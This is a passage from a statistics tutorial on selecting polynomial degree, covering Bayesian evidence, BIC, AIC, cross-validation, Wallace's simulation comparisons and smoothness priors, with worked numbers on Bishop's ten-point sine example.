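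Everything after the multiplication sign is the Occam factor. Its determinant accounts for correlations between coefficients, which matter a great deal when the basis is plain powers of x. The formula is exact for polynomials with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, and is Laplace's approximation for other models.

In the ten-point example, the Occam factor is 0.0014 for degree 3 and 0.0000007 for degree 9, a ratio of about 2,060. The degree-9 curve at its posterior mean makes the targets only 6.9 times as probable as the cubic does. Dividing 2,060 by 6.9 gives a marginal likelihood about 300 times higher for the cubic, a difference of 5.70 in log evidence.

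### An exact identity

The Occam factor needs a peak, and Laplace's approximation needs a Gaussian one. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, dispense with both. Rearranging Bayes' theorem for the coefficients gives

$$p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)=p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{w})\times\frac{p(\mathbf{w}\mid M)}{p(\mathbf{w}\mid\mathbf{t},M)}$$

This holds at every **w** where the posterior density is above zero, including values that fit the data badly. Statisticians knew the formula long before, as "Candidate's formula" or the "basic marginal likelihood identity". It is easy to check on the flat-line model, because that model's only coefficient is the height of the line. With α = 10 and β = 11.1, the model's log evidence was −19.52.

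| height w | log likelihood | log (prior density / posterior density) | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.04 | +0.52 | −19.52 |
| 0.171 (posterior mean) | −18.13 | −1.39 | −19.52 |
| 1 | −54.90 | +35.38 | −19.52 |

A line at height 1 fits the data badly, so its likelihood is low, but its posterior density is low too. Multiplying the likelihood by the ratio of prior to posterior density therefore gives the same marginal likelihood as at any other height.

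Rougier and Priebe apply the identity at the most probable coefficients, where the log evidence equals the log likelihood of the fitted curve minus the logarithm of the factor by which the data raised the density at that point. They call the subtracted term "flexibility" and propose it as the measure of a model's complexity. It is large when a model has many coefficients and the prior leaves them free. Anyone who selects a degree by maximising log likelihood minus some other penalty is therefore in effect maximising the log evidence with a further correction, and should be able to explain what that correction is for. Rougier and Priebe call the case for using the evidence suggestive but not compelling, on both Bayesian and long-run performance grounds. That seems fair, because the identity only rearranges Bayes' theorem and cannot by itself show that the fit-minus-flexibility trade-off is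 the right one for a given purpose.

### What one more coefficient costs as data accumulate

As N grows, the posterior for each coefficient narrows in proportion to 1/√N, and the prior stays as it was. Each coefficient's Occam factor therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and its logarithm falls by ½ ln N. The determinant gives the same result. For large N, ΦᵀΦ is about N times a fixed matrix H, so |A| grows as N to the power M+1, and −½ ln|A| contains the term −½(M+1) ln N. Dropping everything that does not grow with N leaves

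$$\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)\;\approx\;\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid\hat{\mathbf{w}})-\frac{M+1}{2}\ln N$$

where **ŵ** is the least-squares solution. Multiplied by −2, the right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Lower values are better. BIC needs only the best fit, the number of coefficients and the number of data points, and no prior appears in it.

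BIC implicitly assumes a prior. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, derive BIC by setting the width of the prior equal to the width of the likelihood from a single data point, which makes the leftover constant vanish. In the ten-point example, the prior on each shape happens to carry about that much information, 0.9 of a data point, so BIC's penalty per coefficient, ½ ln 10 = 1.151, is close to the exact 1.247. BIC also selects degree 3, favouring it over degree 4 by a factor of 3.2, compared with 3.5 in the exact calculation. With a prior ten times as wide, the exact penalty would be 3.5 per coefficient, but BIC's would still be 1.15.

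Rougier and Priebe warn against BIC because the constant it drops may matter at any sample size one is likely to have. The constant does not grow with N, but ln N grows slowly, reaching only 13.8 for a million data points. Where the exact evidence is available, as it is for polynomials, there is little reason to use BIC except as a quick check.

### From Jeffreys to MacKay

Jefferys and Berger's *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop* traces the connection between Bayesian statistics and Occam's razor to the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who worked on it in the 1920s and 30s. Jeffreys used it for questions such as whether the data justify a single additional parameter. He also favoured simple laws through a "simplicity postulate", which gave them a higher prior probability. The statistician D. R. Bickel distinguishes this from the effect of the evidence, which can raise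 a simple model's posterior probability even when its prior probability is no higher. According to Jefferys and Berger's *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992), the link is only implicit in Jeffreys's 1939 book *Theory of Probability*, and later writers made it explicit. One of them was the physicist Stephen Gull, whose 1988 paper on maximum entropy is MacKay's source for the Occam factor. MacKay credits the framework to Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images, and he wrote his own 1992 paper to bring it to neural network researchers.

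### MacKay's polynomials

That paper also tested the method on two artificial data sets. Set X has 37 points from a curve with sudden breaks in its slope, and set Y comes from a much smoother curve. MacKay fitted both with Legendre polynomials, which give the same curves as the powers of x but are orthogonal over an interval. He fixed the noise at its true level, gave all the coefficients a common prior precision α, and used the evidence to set α for each number of coefficients.

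On set Y the evidence peaks at 11 coefficients, which is degree 10. On set X it peaks at 38 coefficients, one more than the number of data points. This looks like the over-fitting the method should prevent, and MacKay remarks that the closeness of 38 to 37 is suspicious. He takes the result on set Y as proof that the evidence does not always peak at one coefficient per data point. The more likely explanation for set X is that polynomials are smooth everywhere, so they need many terms to fit a sharp corner, and each new term keeps reducing real misfit.

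Other families of curves confirm this. On set X, the best polynomial has a log evidence of −47, while splines, which are curves with a prior against sharp bending, reach −5.6, an advantage of about 10¹⁸ to one. The peak at 38 identifies the best polynomial for these data, but the comparison with splines shows that even the best polynomial is a poor model. On set Y, the polynomials reach 23.8. The highest value, 42.2, belongs to a three-coefficient model built from Hermite functions (polynomials multiplied by a bell curve), the kind of function MacKay used to generate set Y.

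As the number of coefficients increases, the evidence rises steeply to a peak and then declines gently. MacKay calls this shape an "Occam hill" and explains its two slopes by how they grow with the number of data points, N. If a model lacks a shape that the true curve contains, every data point adds to the misfit, so the loss of log evidence grows in proportion to N. A superfluous coefficient lowers the log evidence by only about ½ ln N. In the ten-point example, adding the cubic shape gains 8.9 units of log evidence before a penalty of 1.2. With 100 points from the same sine wave, and the same prior on the height of the curve, the gain would be around 100 units and the penalty 2.4. More data therefore make it very hard to choose too low a degree, but only slowly reduce the chance of choosing one that is a little too high.

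The steepness of the right-hand slope depends on the basis. MacKay found much larger Occam factors with Hermite polynomials, which he took as a sign of a poor match between model and problem. With closely spaced bumps of fixed width, he found no decline in the marginal likelihood.

### Why the true model wins on average

Can the evidence favour a wrong model systematically? Suppose that model H₁ generated the data and H₂ is any other model. MacKay looks at the difference in their log evidence, averaged over all the data sets D that H₁ might produce:

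$$\sum_{D} P(D\mid H_1)\,\ln\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\;\ge\;0$$

The proof uses the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive number z. Setting z = P(D|H₂)/P(D|H₁), multiplying by P(D|H₁) and summing over all data sets shows that the average of ln z under H₁ is at most the sum of H₂'s probabilities minus the sum of H₁'s. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so this average is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the sign gives the result. The average is zero only if the two models give every data set the same probability.

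In the ten-point model, if the truth is a cubic, the cubic model's log evidence exceeds the degree-4 model's by 0.79 on average. If the truth has a fourth-degree coefficient drawn from the prior, the degree-4 model's log evidence is higher by 4.31 on average. These margins differ for the same reason that the two sides of the hill differ.

The proof is about averages, so a single data set can still favour the wrong model. Noise makes the evidence favour degree 4 over a true cubic about one time in ten. The proof also requires H₂ to be fixed before the data arrive. MacKay illustrates why with the "Sure Thing" hypothesis of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which someone constructs afterwards to give probability one to the exact data observed. No hypothesis can have higher evidence, so only a tiny prior probability keeps it from being preferred.

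For polynomials, the most important condition is that "the true model" includes its prior, so the coefficients have to be typical draws from the distribution the analyst wrote down. Suppose the true fourth-degree coefficient is 0.26, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the noise is 0.3. With ten points, the log evidence is then on average 0.44 higher for the false cubic model than for the true quartic. MacKay suspects that something similar explains an example of Skilling's in which a very flexible model beat the true one, and he adds that more data usually correct the error.

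The theorem also gives programmers a way to test code that computes the evidence. They can generate artificial data from each of two models, and if the computed evidence does not favour the right model on average, the program is wrong.

### Three points on a line

Some advocates have gone further, claiming that whenever a simple and a complex theory account for the data equally well, Bayesian updating will more or less inevitably favour the simple one. Belot's *An Automatic Ockham's Razor for Bayesians?* (*Erkenntnis*, 2018) shows that this claim fails for a simple curve-fitting problem.

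Belot proves that three data points lying exactly on a line can make the theory that the true curve is cubic more probable than the theory that it is linear. Intuitively the points support the linear theory, because a cubic could have put the third point anywhere. His proof allows any prior that gives some probability to every polynomial with rational coefficients, and noise whose most probable value is zero. For any cubic, the result holds when the three points also lie on that cubic and at least one of them is far enough from x = 0. (A line can cross a cubic three times.)

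The proof relies on the fact that probabilities over lines must sum to one, so a finite number of lines have almost all of the linear theory's probability. Far from the origin, the cubic is so far from each of these lines that points on it are almost impossible under any of them. The remaining lines have almost no prior probability. The chosen cubic has a fixed prior probability and fits the points perfectly, however far out they are.

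Under Bishop's prior, which has a standard deviation of about 14 on each coefficient, "far enough" need not be very far. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and three points at x = −10, 0 and 10 have targets −1,000, 0 and 1,000. These points lie both on a line of slope 100 and on y = x³, and the evidence for the cubic model is about 190,000 times that for the linear model. If the targets are instead −10, 0 and 10, which lie on a line of slope 1, the evidence for the linear model is about 380,000 times that for the cubic model.

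A Bayesian can accept the mathematics and deny that anything has gone wrong. Under that prior, a slope of 100 is seven standard deviations from the mean, while a coefficient of 1 on x³ is ordinary. The best line fits the points as well as the best cubic does, but the linear model, with its prior, gave these points a very low probability. MacKay defines a model to include its prior, so the two models did not account for the data equally well. Someone who thinks steep lines are plausible should have used a wider prior on the slope, which would be a different model with different evidence.

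The remaining dispute is over how typical such data sets are. Belot regards them as typical, because any interval around zero is finite and infinitely much of the x-axis lies outside it. He concedes that Bayesians might prefer to measure typicality by probability, but in his set-up the prior gives no probabilities to the values of x at which the points will fall. Bayesians do not seem to need those probabilities. Once the three values of x are fixed, wherever they are, we can collect all the data sets that are at least K times as probable under the cubic model as under the linear model. Their total probability under the cubic model is at most one, so under the linear model it is at most 1/K. If the truth is a line drawn from the linear model's prior, data that favour the cubic by a factor of 1,000 or more therefore turn up with probability at most 1/1,000, whatever the inputs.

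Belot's result therefore refutes the claim that collinear points always support the line, but it does not affect the normalisation argument or the theorem about averages. It also shows how much can depend on the scale of the prior relative to the range of x, which in Bishop's example is only 0 to 1.

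## Choosing the degree by error on new data

Someone who fits a curve to predict new measurements can estimate each degree's error on new data and keep the degree with the smallest error. This error is the quantity that matters for prediction, and measuring it requires neither a prior over the coefficients nor a belief that the true curve is a polynomial. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, attribute the popularity of data splitting to its weak assumptions, essentially that the points are independent draws from the same source.

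### Test risk, bias and variance

The test error of a fitted curve depends on which noisy sample the analyst happened to get and on which test points happened to follow. The test risk averages over both. Let f be the true curve, σ² the noise variance and y the fitted curve, which varies from one training sample to the next. At a given x, the error on a new target t splits into three parts:

$$t-y=(t-f)+(f-\mathbb{E}[y])+(\mathbb{E}[y]-y)$$

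Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, because the new noise is independent of the training noise and because y deviates from its own average by zero on average. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,(t-y)^2=\sigma^2+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]-f\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y)$$

The first term is noise, which no curve can predict. The second is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the fits from infinitely many samples. The third is the variance, which measures how much a single fit differs from that average. A straight line fitted to the sine has a large bias and a small variance, while a degree-9 polynomial has a small bias and a large variance.

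Bishop doubts that the bias-variance split is of much practical use, since it averages over many data sets and the analyst has only one. An analyst who had many would do better to pool them. This is a fair objection to using the split to choose a degree. But when the true curve is known, the bias and variance of a polynomial fit can be calculated exactly, and they show what any method of choosing the degree should aim for.

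Take the ten orthogonal shapes from the evidence calculation, scaled to unit length. Let θ_k be the projection of the true curve on shape k, so that the noisy data have projection c_k = θ_k + noise, with noise variance σ². Least squares with degree M sets the fitted projection to c_k for every k up to M and to zero beyond. Each fitted shape therefore contributes an expected squared error of σ², and each omitted shape contributes θ_k². Dividing the total by N gives the excess risk, meaning the test risk above σ², for new measurements at the same N inputs:

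$$\text{excess risk}=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{k>M}\theta_k^2+(M+1)\,\sigma^2\Bigr)$$

The sum over omitted shapes is the squared bias. The other term is the variance, which grows by σ²/N with every coefficient, useful or not. The values for the sine curve at Bishop's ten inputs, with σ² = 0.09, are as follows.

| degree | θ² of the added shape | squared bias | variance | excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
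| 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.009 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 1.8528 | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 2.5819 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.0651 | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 9 | below 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Degree 3 has the lowest risk, but the risk at degree 4 is only 0.009 higher. With the noise included, the expected RMS error is 0.61 for a straight line (degree 1), 0.36 at degree 3 and 0.41 at degree 8. Choosing a degree that is too low by two therefore raises the error far more than choosing one that is too high by five.

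Adding a shape lowers the risk when θ² exceeds σ², which is 0.09 here. The sine's fifth-degree component, at 0.0651, is also too weak to pass this test.

### Between the inputs

The table covers only predictions at the ten inputs, which makes degree 9 look harmless. The degree-9 curve passes through every target, so its error at each input is that target's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.3.

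Between inputs, the height of the degree-9 curve is a weighted sum of all ten targets, and near the ends the weights are large and alternate in sign. At x = 1/18, halfway between the first two inputs, the weights are as large as 3.3 in absolute value and their squares sum to 37.7. The noise in the height therefore has a variance of 37.7 × 0.09 = 3.4, or a standard deviation of 1.84, compared with 0.19 for the cubic. At x = 1/2 the weights are small, and the degree-9 curve has a standard deviation of 0.26. Bishop's fit shows the same pattern, with an error of 2.9 at x = 1/18 and 0.18 in the middle.

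The excess risk averaged over the whole interval from 0 to 1 is about 0.036 for degree 3, 0.14 for degree 8 and 0.6 for degree 9. Degree 9 was about twice as bad as the cubic at the inputs, but it is about seventeen times as bad over the interval.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, argue that most of the classical theory assumes predictions at the training inputs, which is rarely what people want. They prove that for least squares, when old and new inputs are random draws from one distribution, the expected error at new inputs is never smaller than at the old ones. Both the bias and the variance can only go up. (The cubic's slight improvement here, from 0.043 to 0.036, doesn't contradict them. Bishop's inputs are a fixed grid with a point at each extreme, where a fitted polynomial is least certain.)

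### AIC: correcting the training error

The analyst doesn't know the θ's, but can see the training error. Its expected value follows from the same bookkeeping. The fitted shapes leave no residual, and each omitted shape leaves θ_k² + σ², so the average squared training error is expected to be

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{k>M}\theta_k^2+(N-M-1)\,\sigma^2\Bigr)$$

At the same inputs, the test risk exceeds the expected training error by 2(M+1)σ²/N, a gap called the optimism of the training error. Mallows' C_p adds this gap to the training error to estimate the test risk without new data. For Bishop's ten targets, it gives 0.250 at degree 1, 0.107 at degree 3, 0.125 at degree 4 and 0.180 at degree 9. The true values are 0.373, 0.133, 0.142 and 0.180. The estimate for the straight line is much too low, but degree 3 still has the lowest estimate.

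The Akaike information criterion (AIC) extends the idea to any model with a likelihood. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) describes AIC as approximating the out-of-sample loss by the in-sample loss plus a correction. AIC equals −2 ln L + 2k, where L is the likelihood at the best fit and k is the number of coefficients, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. When the noise is Gaussian with known variance, AIC ranks the degrees exactly as C_p does.

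*What is in the model?* (2025) sets AIC beside BIC, which has k ln N in place of 2k. On the scale of the log evidence, each coefficient costs 1 under AIC and ½ ln N under BIC:

| N | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.45 |

For ten points the two criteria charge nearly the same, and AIC too selects degree 3.

With orthogonal shapes, each criterion amounts to a significance test on each coefficient. *Identifying important predictors in large data bases* (2020) reports that AIC admits a superfluous term 15.7% of the time, with eight points or with 100. BIC does so about 15% of the time with eight points and about 3% with 100. AIC's constant rate is defensible because a superfluous coefficient adds only σ²/N to the risk, which shrinks as data accumulate. BIC is meant to find the right model, which is a different goal. Which criterion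 does better with many points depends on whether the true curve is a polynomial.

### Cross-validation

AIC requires a likelihood. C_p requires the noise variance and assumes that predictions will be made at the training inputs. Cross-validation avoids these requirements by measuring each fit's error on points left out of that fit.

The simplest version is the hold-out, the single split described earlier, where the part set aside is called the validation set. If the analyst tries many designs against the same validation set, the choice starts to fit that set's noise too, so Bishop advises keeping a third set for a final check. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) demonstrates the hold-out on polynomials. In its example, the training error keeps falling as the order increases, while the held-out error falls and then rises, with its minimum at order 5.

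In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into k groups. For each group, the analyst fits to the other groups and scores the prediction on the omitted one, then averages the k scores. This uses every point for both fitting and scoring. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, where k equals the number of points.

Leave-one-out seems to require N fits per degree, but for least squares one is enough. Let h_i be the leverage of point i, the amount by which the fitted curve at x_i rises when the target t_i rises by 1. Suppose the analyst omits point i, fits the rest, and gets the prediction ŷ at x_i. Adding a fake target equal to ŷ would not change the fit, since the curve already passes through it. Moving the fake target to the real value t_i then shifts the curve at x_i by h_i(t_i − ŷ). The ordinary residual r_i is what remains of the gap, (1 − h_i)(t_i − ŷ), and so

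$$t_i-\hat y=\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}$$

The next table applies this to Bishop's ten points. All entries are RMS errors. The second column is the expected error for new measurements at the ten inputs, and computing it requires knowing the sine curve.

| degree | true expected error | C_p estimate | leave-one-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
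| 3 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 53 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.42 | undefined |

Leave-one-out also selects degree 3, and it penalizes high degrees much more heavily. The leave-one-out error of 53 at degree 8 comes almost entirely from the two end points. Without the first point, the degree-8 polynomial passes exactly through the other nine, and extending it one step to the left misses the omitted target by 117.27, the same noise-dominated bracket that set the top coefficient of the degree-9 fit. Predictions inside the interval don't need this extrapolation, so 53 greatly overstates their likely error at degree 8. It does reflect a real instability, though, which C_p misses completely because it considers only the ten inputs.

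At degree 9 the leverages are all 1, the residuals are all 0, and the formula gives 0/0, because the nine points left after removing one cannot determine ten coefficients. The same problem arises in *First-Principles Identification of Higher-Order Configurational Energy Terms and Their Magnetic-State Dependence* (2026), a materials-science paper that fits polynomials to computed energies. It reports no leave-one-out error for a cubic model with eight terms and eight data points.

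Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage h_i with the average leverage, (M+1)/N. It needs only the training error and the number of coefficients, but it ignores how leverage depends on where the points are. On Bishop's data, it estimates an RMS error of 1.7 for degree 8.

### Wallace's experiments on polynomial order

One data set on which every method selects degree 3 can't show how the methods differ. In the 1990s, Cherkassky, Mulier and Vapnik compared several methods on simulated noisy data from a known curve. Wallace repeated and extended their study in *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* (1997).

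In each experiment Wallace fixed a target function, a noise level and a number of points N, then generated 1,000 data sets with inputs drawn at random from −1 to 1. For each data set the program fitted least-squares polynomials up to degree 20 (or N − 2 if that was lower), and every method chose from these. The score was the average squared distance between the chosen polynomial and the noise-free target at fresh random inputs, so it estimates excess risk.

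Four of the methods multiply the training error by a factor that grows with p, the number of coefficients divided by N. They are Akaike's final prediction error (FPE), a predecessor of AIC with the factor (1+p)/(1−p); GCV, with 1/(1−p)²; a version of Schwarz's criterion; and a rule that Cherkassky and colleagues derived from the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of curves is. Wallace added minimum message length (MML), which he had helped develop. It selects the degree that gives the shortest message stating the polynomial and the noise level, then the data given these. MML is closely related to the evidence. It puts a Gaussian prior on the coefficients of orthogonal polynomials and sets the prior's scale from the size of the observed targets.

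The table gives average errors for some of the experiments. "Best" is the average error from picking the best polynomial on the list each time, which would require knowing the true curve.

| target | N | noise s.d. | best | MML | VC | FPE | Schwarz | GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared sine | 10 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.186 | 3.50 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| squared sine | 30 | 0.061 | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 0.229 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 0.670 |
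| squared sine | 100 | 4.7 | 0.351 | 0.640 | 0.355 | 2.92 | 1.74 | 2.47 |
| logarithm | 20 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.549 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| logarithm | 300 | 0.097 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| V-shape | 20 | 0.043 | 0.0024 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.765 |
| curve with a jump | 50 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 2.65 | 4.36 | 4.37 | 4.04 |

MML had the lowest average error in nearly every experiment with few points, often by a factor of ten or more. The VC rule had lower error on the squared sine with 100 points and noise at least twice as large as the signal, where a constant or a sloping line was about the best fit available and the VC rule almost always chose one. With 300 points from the logarithm, the three classical formulas had lower error than both MML and the VC rule, and Wallace accepts that nobody should dismiss them when data are plentiful.

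The averages overstate how often the other methods went wrong. With 30 points from the squared sine at low noise, the VC rule had a slightly lower median error than MML (0.0043 against 0.0047), but a few terrible choices of degree made its average error twelve times as high as MML's. Wallace points out that the earlier study concealed these cases by reporting percentiles without averages.

The classical formulas fail with few points partly because they estimate the noise from the residuals of the fit they are scoring. With ten points, a degree-8 fit leaves only one component of the noise unfitted, and about 8% of the time that component is smaller than a tenth of a noise standard deviation. FPE multiplies the training error by 19 at degree 8, which is not enough to compensate when that error is close to zero by chance. In the ten-point experiment, FPE chose degree 5 or higher in 903 of the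 1,000 cases. Random inputs made this worse by leaving gaps where a high-degree curve could swing widely without raising the training error.

Wallace's experiments test the standard criteria less directly than the column headings suggest. His Schwarz factor is 1 + ½ ln(N) p/(1−p), but substituting the estimated noise variance into BIC gives the same expression without the ½. His version is therefore laxer than FPE below about 55 points, which explains why it did slightly worse in the small samples. Even with the full penalty, it would probably have performed much like FPE at N = 10, where ln N is 2.3 and FPE's corresponding number is 2. He also ran only the GCV shortcut, not k-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation, so the results do not establish how well a degree can be chosen by predicting omitted points. They do show that a method with a prior, designed for another purpose, can have the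 lowest prediction error of the methods compared.

The results of such comparisons also depend on who runs them. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in a 2001 textbook that the VC approach performed poorly. Cherkassky and Ma responded in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* (2003) with their own comparisons of the VC approach with AIC and BIC. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"* (2003), where they admitted careless errors in their simulation and said they had softened their verdict to "mixed".

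### Noisy estimates and held-back data

The most common objection to measuring prediction error is that the measurement is noisy. Even with 100 test points and σ = 0.3, the noise in the test points alone gives the average squared error a standard deviation of 0.013, which is larger than the difference in risk between degrees 3 and 4.

Choosing between two degrees requires only the difference between their errors, and most of the noise is common to both. If two curves differ by an RMS distance of 0.08, as the degree-3 and degree-8 fits do at Bishop's inputs, the noise in the difference between their errors on those 100 points has a standard deviation of about 0.005. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) compares two machine-learning methods on 1,600 points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the cross-validated errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution,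 but within each repetition the more accurate method consistently had the lower error. Wager proves that the shared noise cancels as N grows.

His proof covers only methods whose error shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, which excludes the most important case for choosing a degree. If the truth is a cubic, the cubic and quartic fits both improve at the rate 1/√N, and the gap between them is as small as the noise in measuring it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that standard cross-validation therefore has a fixed chance of choosing the slightly overfitted model, however many points there are. Avoiding this requires a split in which the share of the data used for fitting shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, found leave-one-out so poor at selecting linear models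 that they recommended classical significance tests instead.

How much it matters if the chosen degree is too high depends on the goal. Arlot and Celisse distinguish choosing a model to predict well from choosing one to identify the true model, and a method can be good at the first and bad at the second. For example, if ten points come from a cubic with noise of standard deviation 0.3, fitting a quartic instead of a cubic raises the squared error at the inputs by only 0.009 on average, but the degree is still wrong.

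Bishop also complained that holding data back wastes it, which is plainly true of a single hold-out from ten points. Cross-validation reduces the waste, and the analyst can refit the chosen degree to all the data afterward. The scores still come from fits to smaller samples, however. In five-fold cross-validation on ten points, each fit uses eight, which raises the variance term by roughly a quarter, from (M+1)σ²/10 to (M+1)σ²/8, and favours lower degrees. Leave-one-out cross-validation nearly removes this effect. Bishop also objects to the number of fits, which multiplies quickly when a model has several settings to tune, but a polynomial has only its degree to tune, and the leverage formula needs one fit per degree.

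## Using a high degree with a prior that favours smooth curves

Selecting a degree makes most sense if a polynomial of some low degree might have generated the data. Many Bayesians doubt that this is ever the case. *Occam's Razor* (Rasmussen and Ghahramani, 2001) describes their view that there is no statistical reason to limit the number of terms, however few the data points, because nobody seriously believes that a handful of fixed functions generated the data. On this view, the analyst should include as many terms as the computer can handle instead of choosing a degree, and use the prior to specify what sort of curve to expect.

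Gelman argued for this approach in his 2011 blog exchange with MacKay. He quoted the statistician Radford Neal, who argued that if a simple model beats a complex one on an evidently complex problem, one should build a different complex model that captures what the simple one got right. Gelman particularly disliked calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero. The 0.71 probability for degree 3 in the ten-point example is a calculation of this kind, applied to every coefficient above the third. He preferred to keep the coefficient and shrink it towards zero. MacKay agreed that people should use models "the size of a house", and replied that his point about wiggliness held for those models too.

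### A step function and 24 points

Rasmussen and Ghahramani tested both positions on one small data set. The true function jumps from −1 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 24 inputs lie in two clumps of 16 and 8 separated by a gap, and the jump falls in the middle of the larger clump. The models are Fourier series, which sum sine and cosine waves instead of powers of x. A series of order D has a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each frequency from 1 to D, so it has 2D + 1 coefficients. No finite number of waves can reproduce a jump, so none of the models contains the true function.

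In one version, all the coefficients have the same prior variance. The evidence for orders 0 to 11 then forms the usual hill, with its peak near order 6. However, the order-6 fit confidently predicts a dip in the gap between the clumps, where there are no data.

In the other version, the prior precision of a coefficient grows as the cube of its frequency, so the coefficient at frequency 2 has an eighth of the prior variance of the one at frequency 1. As the order increases, the evidence rises and then levels off. Once the order is large enough, adding more waves hardly changes the predictions or their error bars, and the error bars look more reasonable than those of the order-6 fit.

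The penalty from the ten-point example, about ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) per coefficient, explains the difference. If the prior variance s² is the same for every coefficient, each new one adds the same penalty and the total grows without limit. If s² shrinks quickly from one coefficient to the next, the later penalties add up to almost nothing.

The cube was an arbitrary choice, so Rasmussen and Ghahramani fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 coefficients for 24 points, and let the exponent vary. The evidence peaks at an exponent of about 3. A small exponent puts most of the prior probability on jagged functions, and a large one puts it on very smooth functions. The evidence therefore still favours a particular level of complexity, but this is the complexity of the functions that the prior makes likely, not the number of coefficients. Rasmussen and Ghahramani conclude that Occam's razor is at work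 on both views.

### MacKay's bumps and splines

MacKay had found the same difference nine years earlier, on the 37 points of set X. The marginal likelihood had an Occam hill for his polynomials but not for his fixed-width bumps. The width of the bumps limits how fast the curve can vary, so extra bumps add no new predictions that would lower the marginal likelihood.

MacKay's splines were also Fourier series, with a prior precision proportional to the frequency raised to a power p. With p = 4 and unlimited terms, this gives the ordinary cubic spline. Each added term lowered the evidence when p was 0 or 1, but extra terms did not lower it when p was 3, 4 or 6. MacKay's p is the same quantity as Rasmussen and Ghahramani's exponent, so the two sets of results fit into one table. Its third column follows from summing the prior variances.

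| exponent | curves drawn from the prior at very high order | share of prior variance in frequencies 1 to 6 | penalty for extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | discontinuous | falls towards 0 | keeps growing |
| 2 | continuous but jagged, like Brownian motion | 91% | borderline |
| 3 | borderline smooth | 99% | none |
| 4 | smooth | 99.9% | none |

MacKay also used the evidence to choose p. On set X, splines reached a log evidence of −5.6 with p = 3, compared with −9.5 for p = 2 and −13.2 for p = 4. On the smoother set Y, p = 4 was best and p = 5 was nearly as good. Bump models belong to the same family, because a bump model is equivalent to a Fourier series whose prior variances are determined by the shape of the bump.

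### A polynomial with penalties that grow with degree

The same idea works for powers of x. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial of high degree J by minimising

$$-\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{w}) + \sum_{j=0}^{J} c^{\,j}\,w_j^2, \qquad c>1$$

The penalty on each coefficient is c times the penalty on the coefficient of the previous power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, many high-degree curves fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If fitting the data requires more curvature, the polynomial can still use higher powers, with a larger penalty. Wilson compared this penalised polynomial at degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, on three problems of varying complexity and with training sets of many sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial was as good as the others or better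 throughout.

Wilson also criticises Bishop's plot, calling the peak at degree 3 "simply an artifact of a bad prior". Bishop gave every coefficient the same prior variance. Wilson argues that the evidence could have favoured an arbitrarily high degree if Bishop had given the coefficients of higher powers smaller variances.

We can check this on Bishop's ten points. We use the same ten orthogonal shapes and noise variance σ² = 0.09, but the prior variance s² now halves with each degree and equals its earlier value of 1 at degree 3. The "share kept" is s²/(s² + σ²), the fraction of each projection that remains in the posterior mean.

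| degree | prior variance | share kept | penalty | log evidence | log evidence with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.99 | 2.25 | −0.34 | 0.52 |
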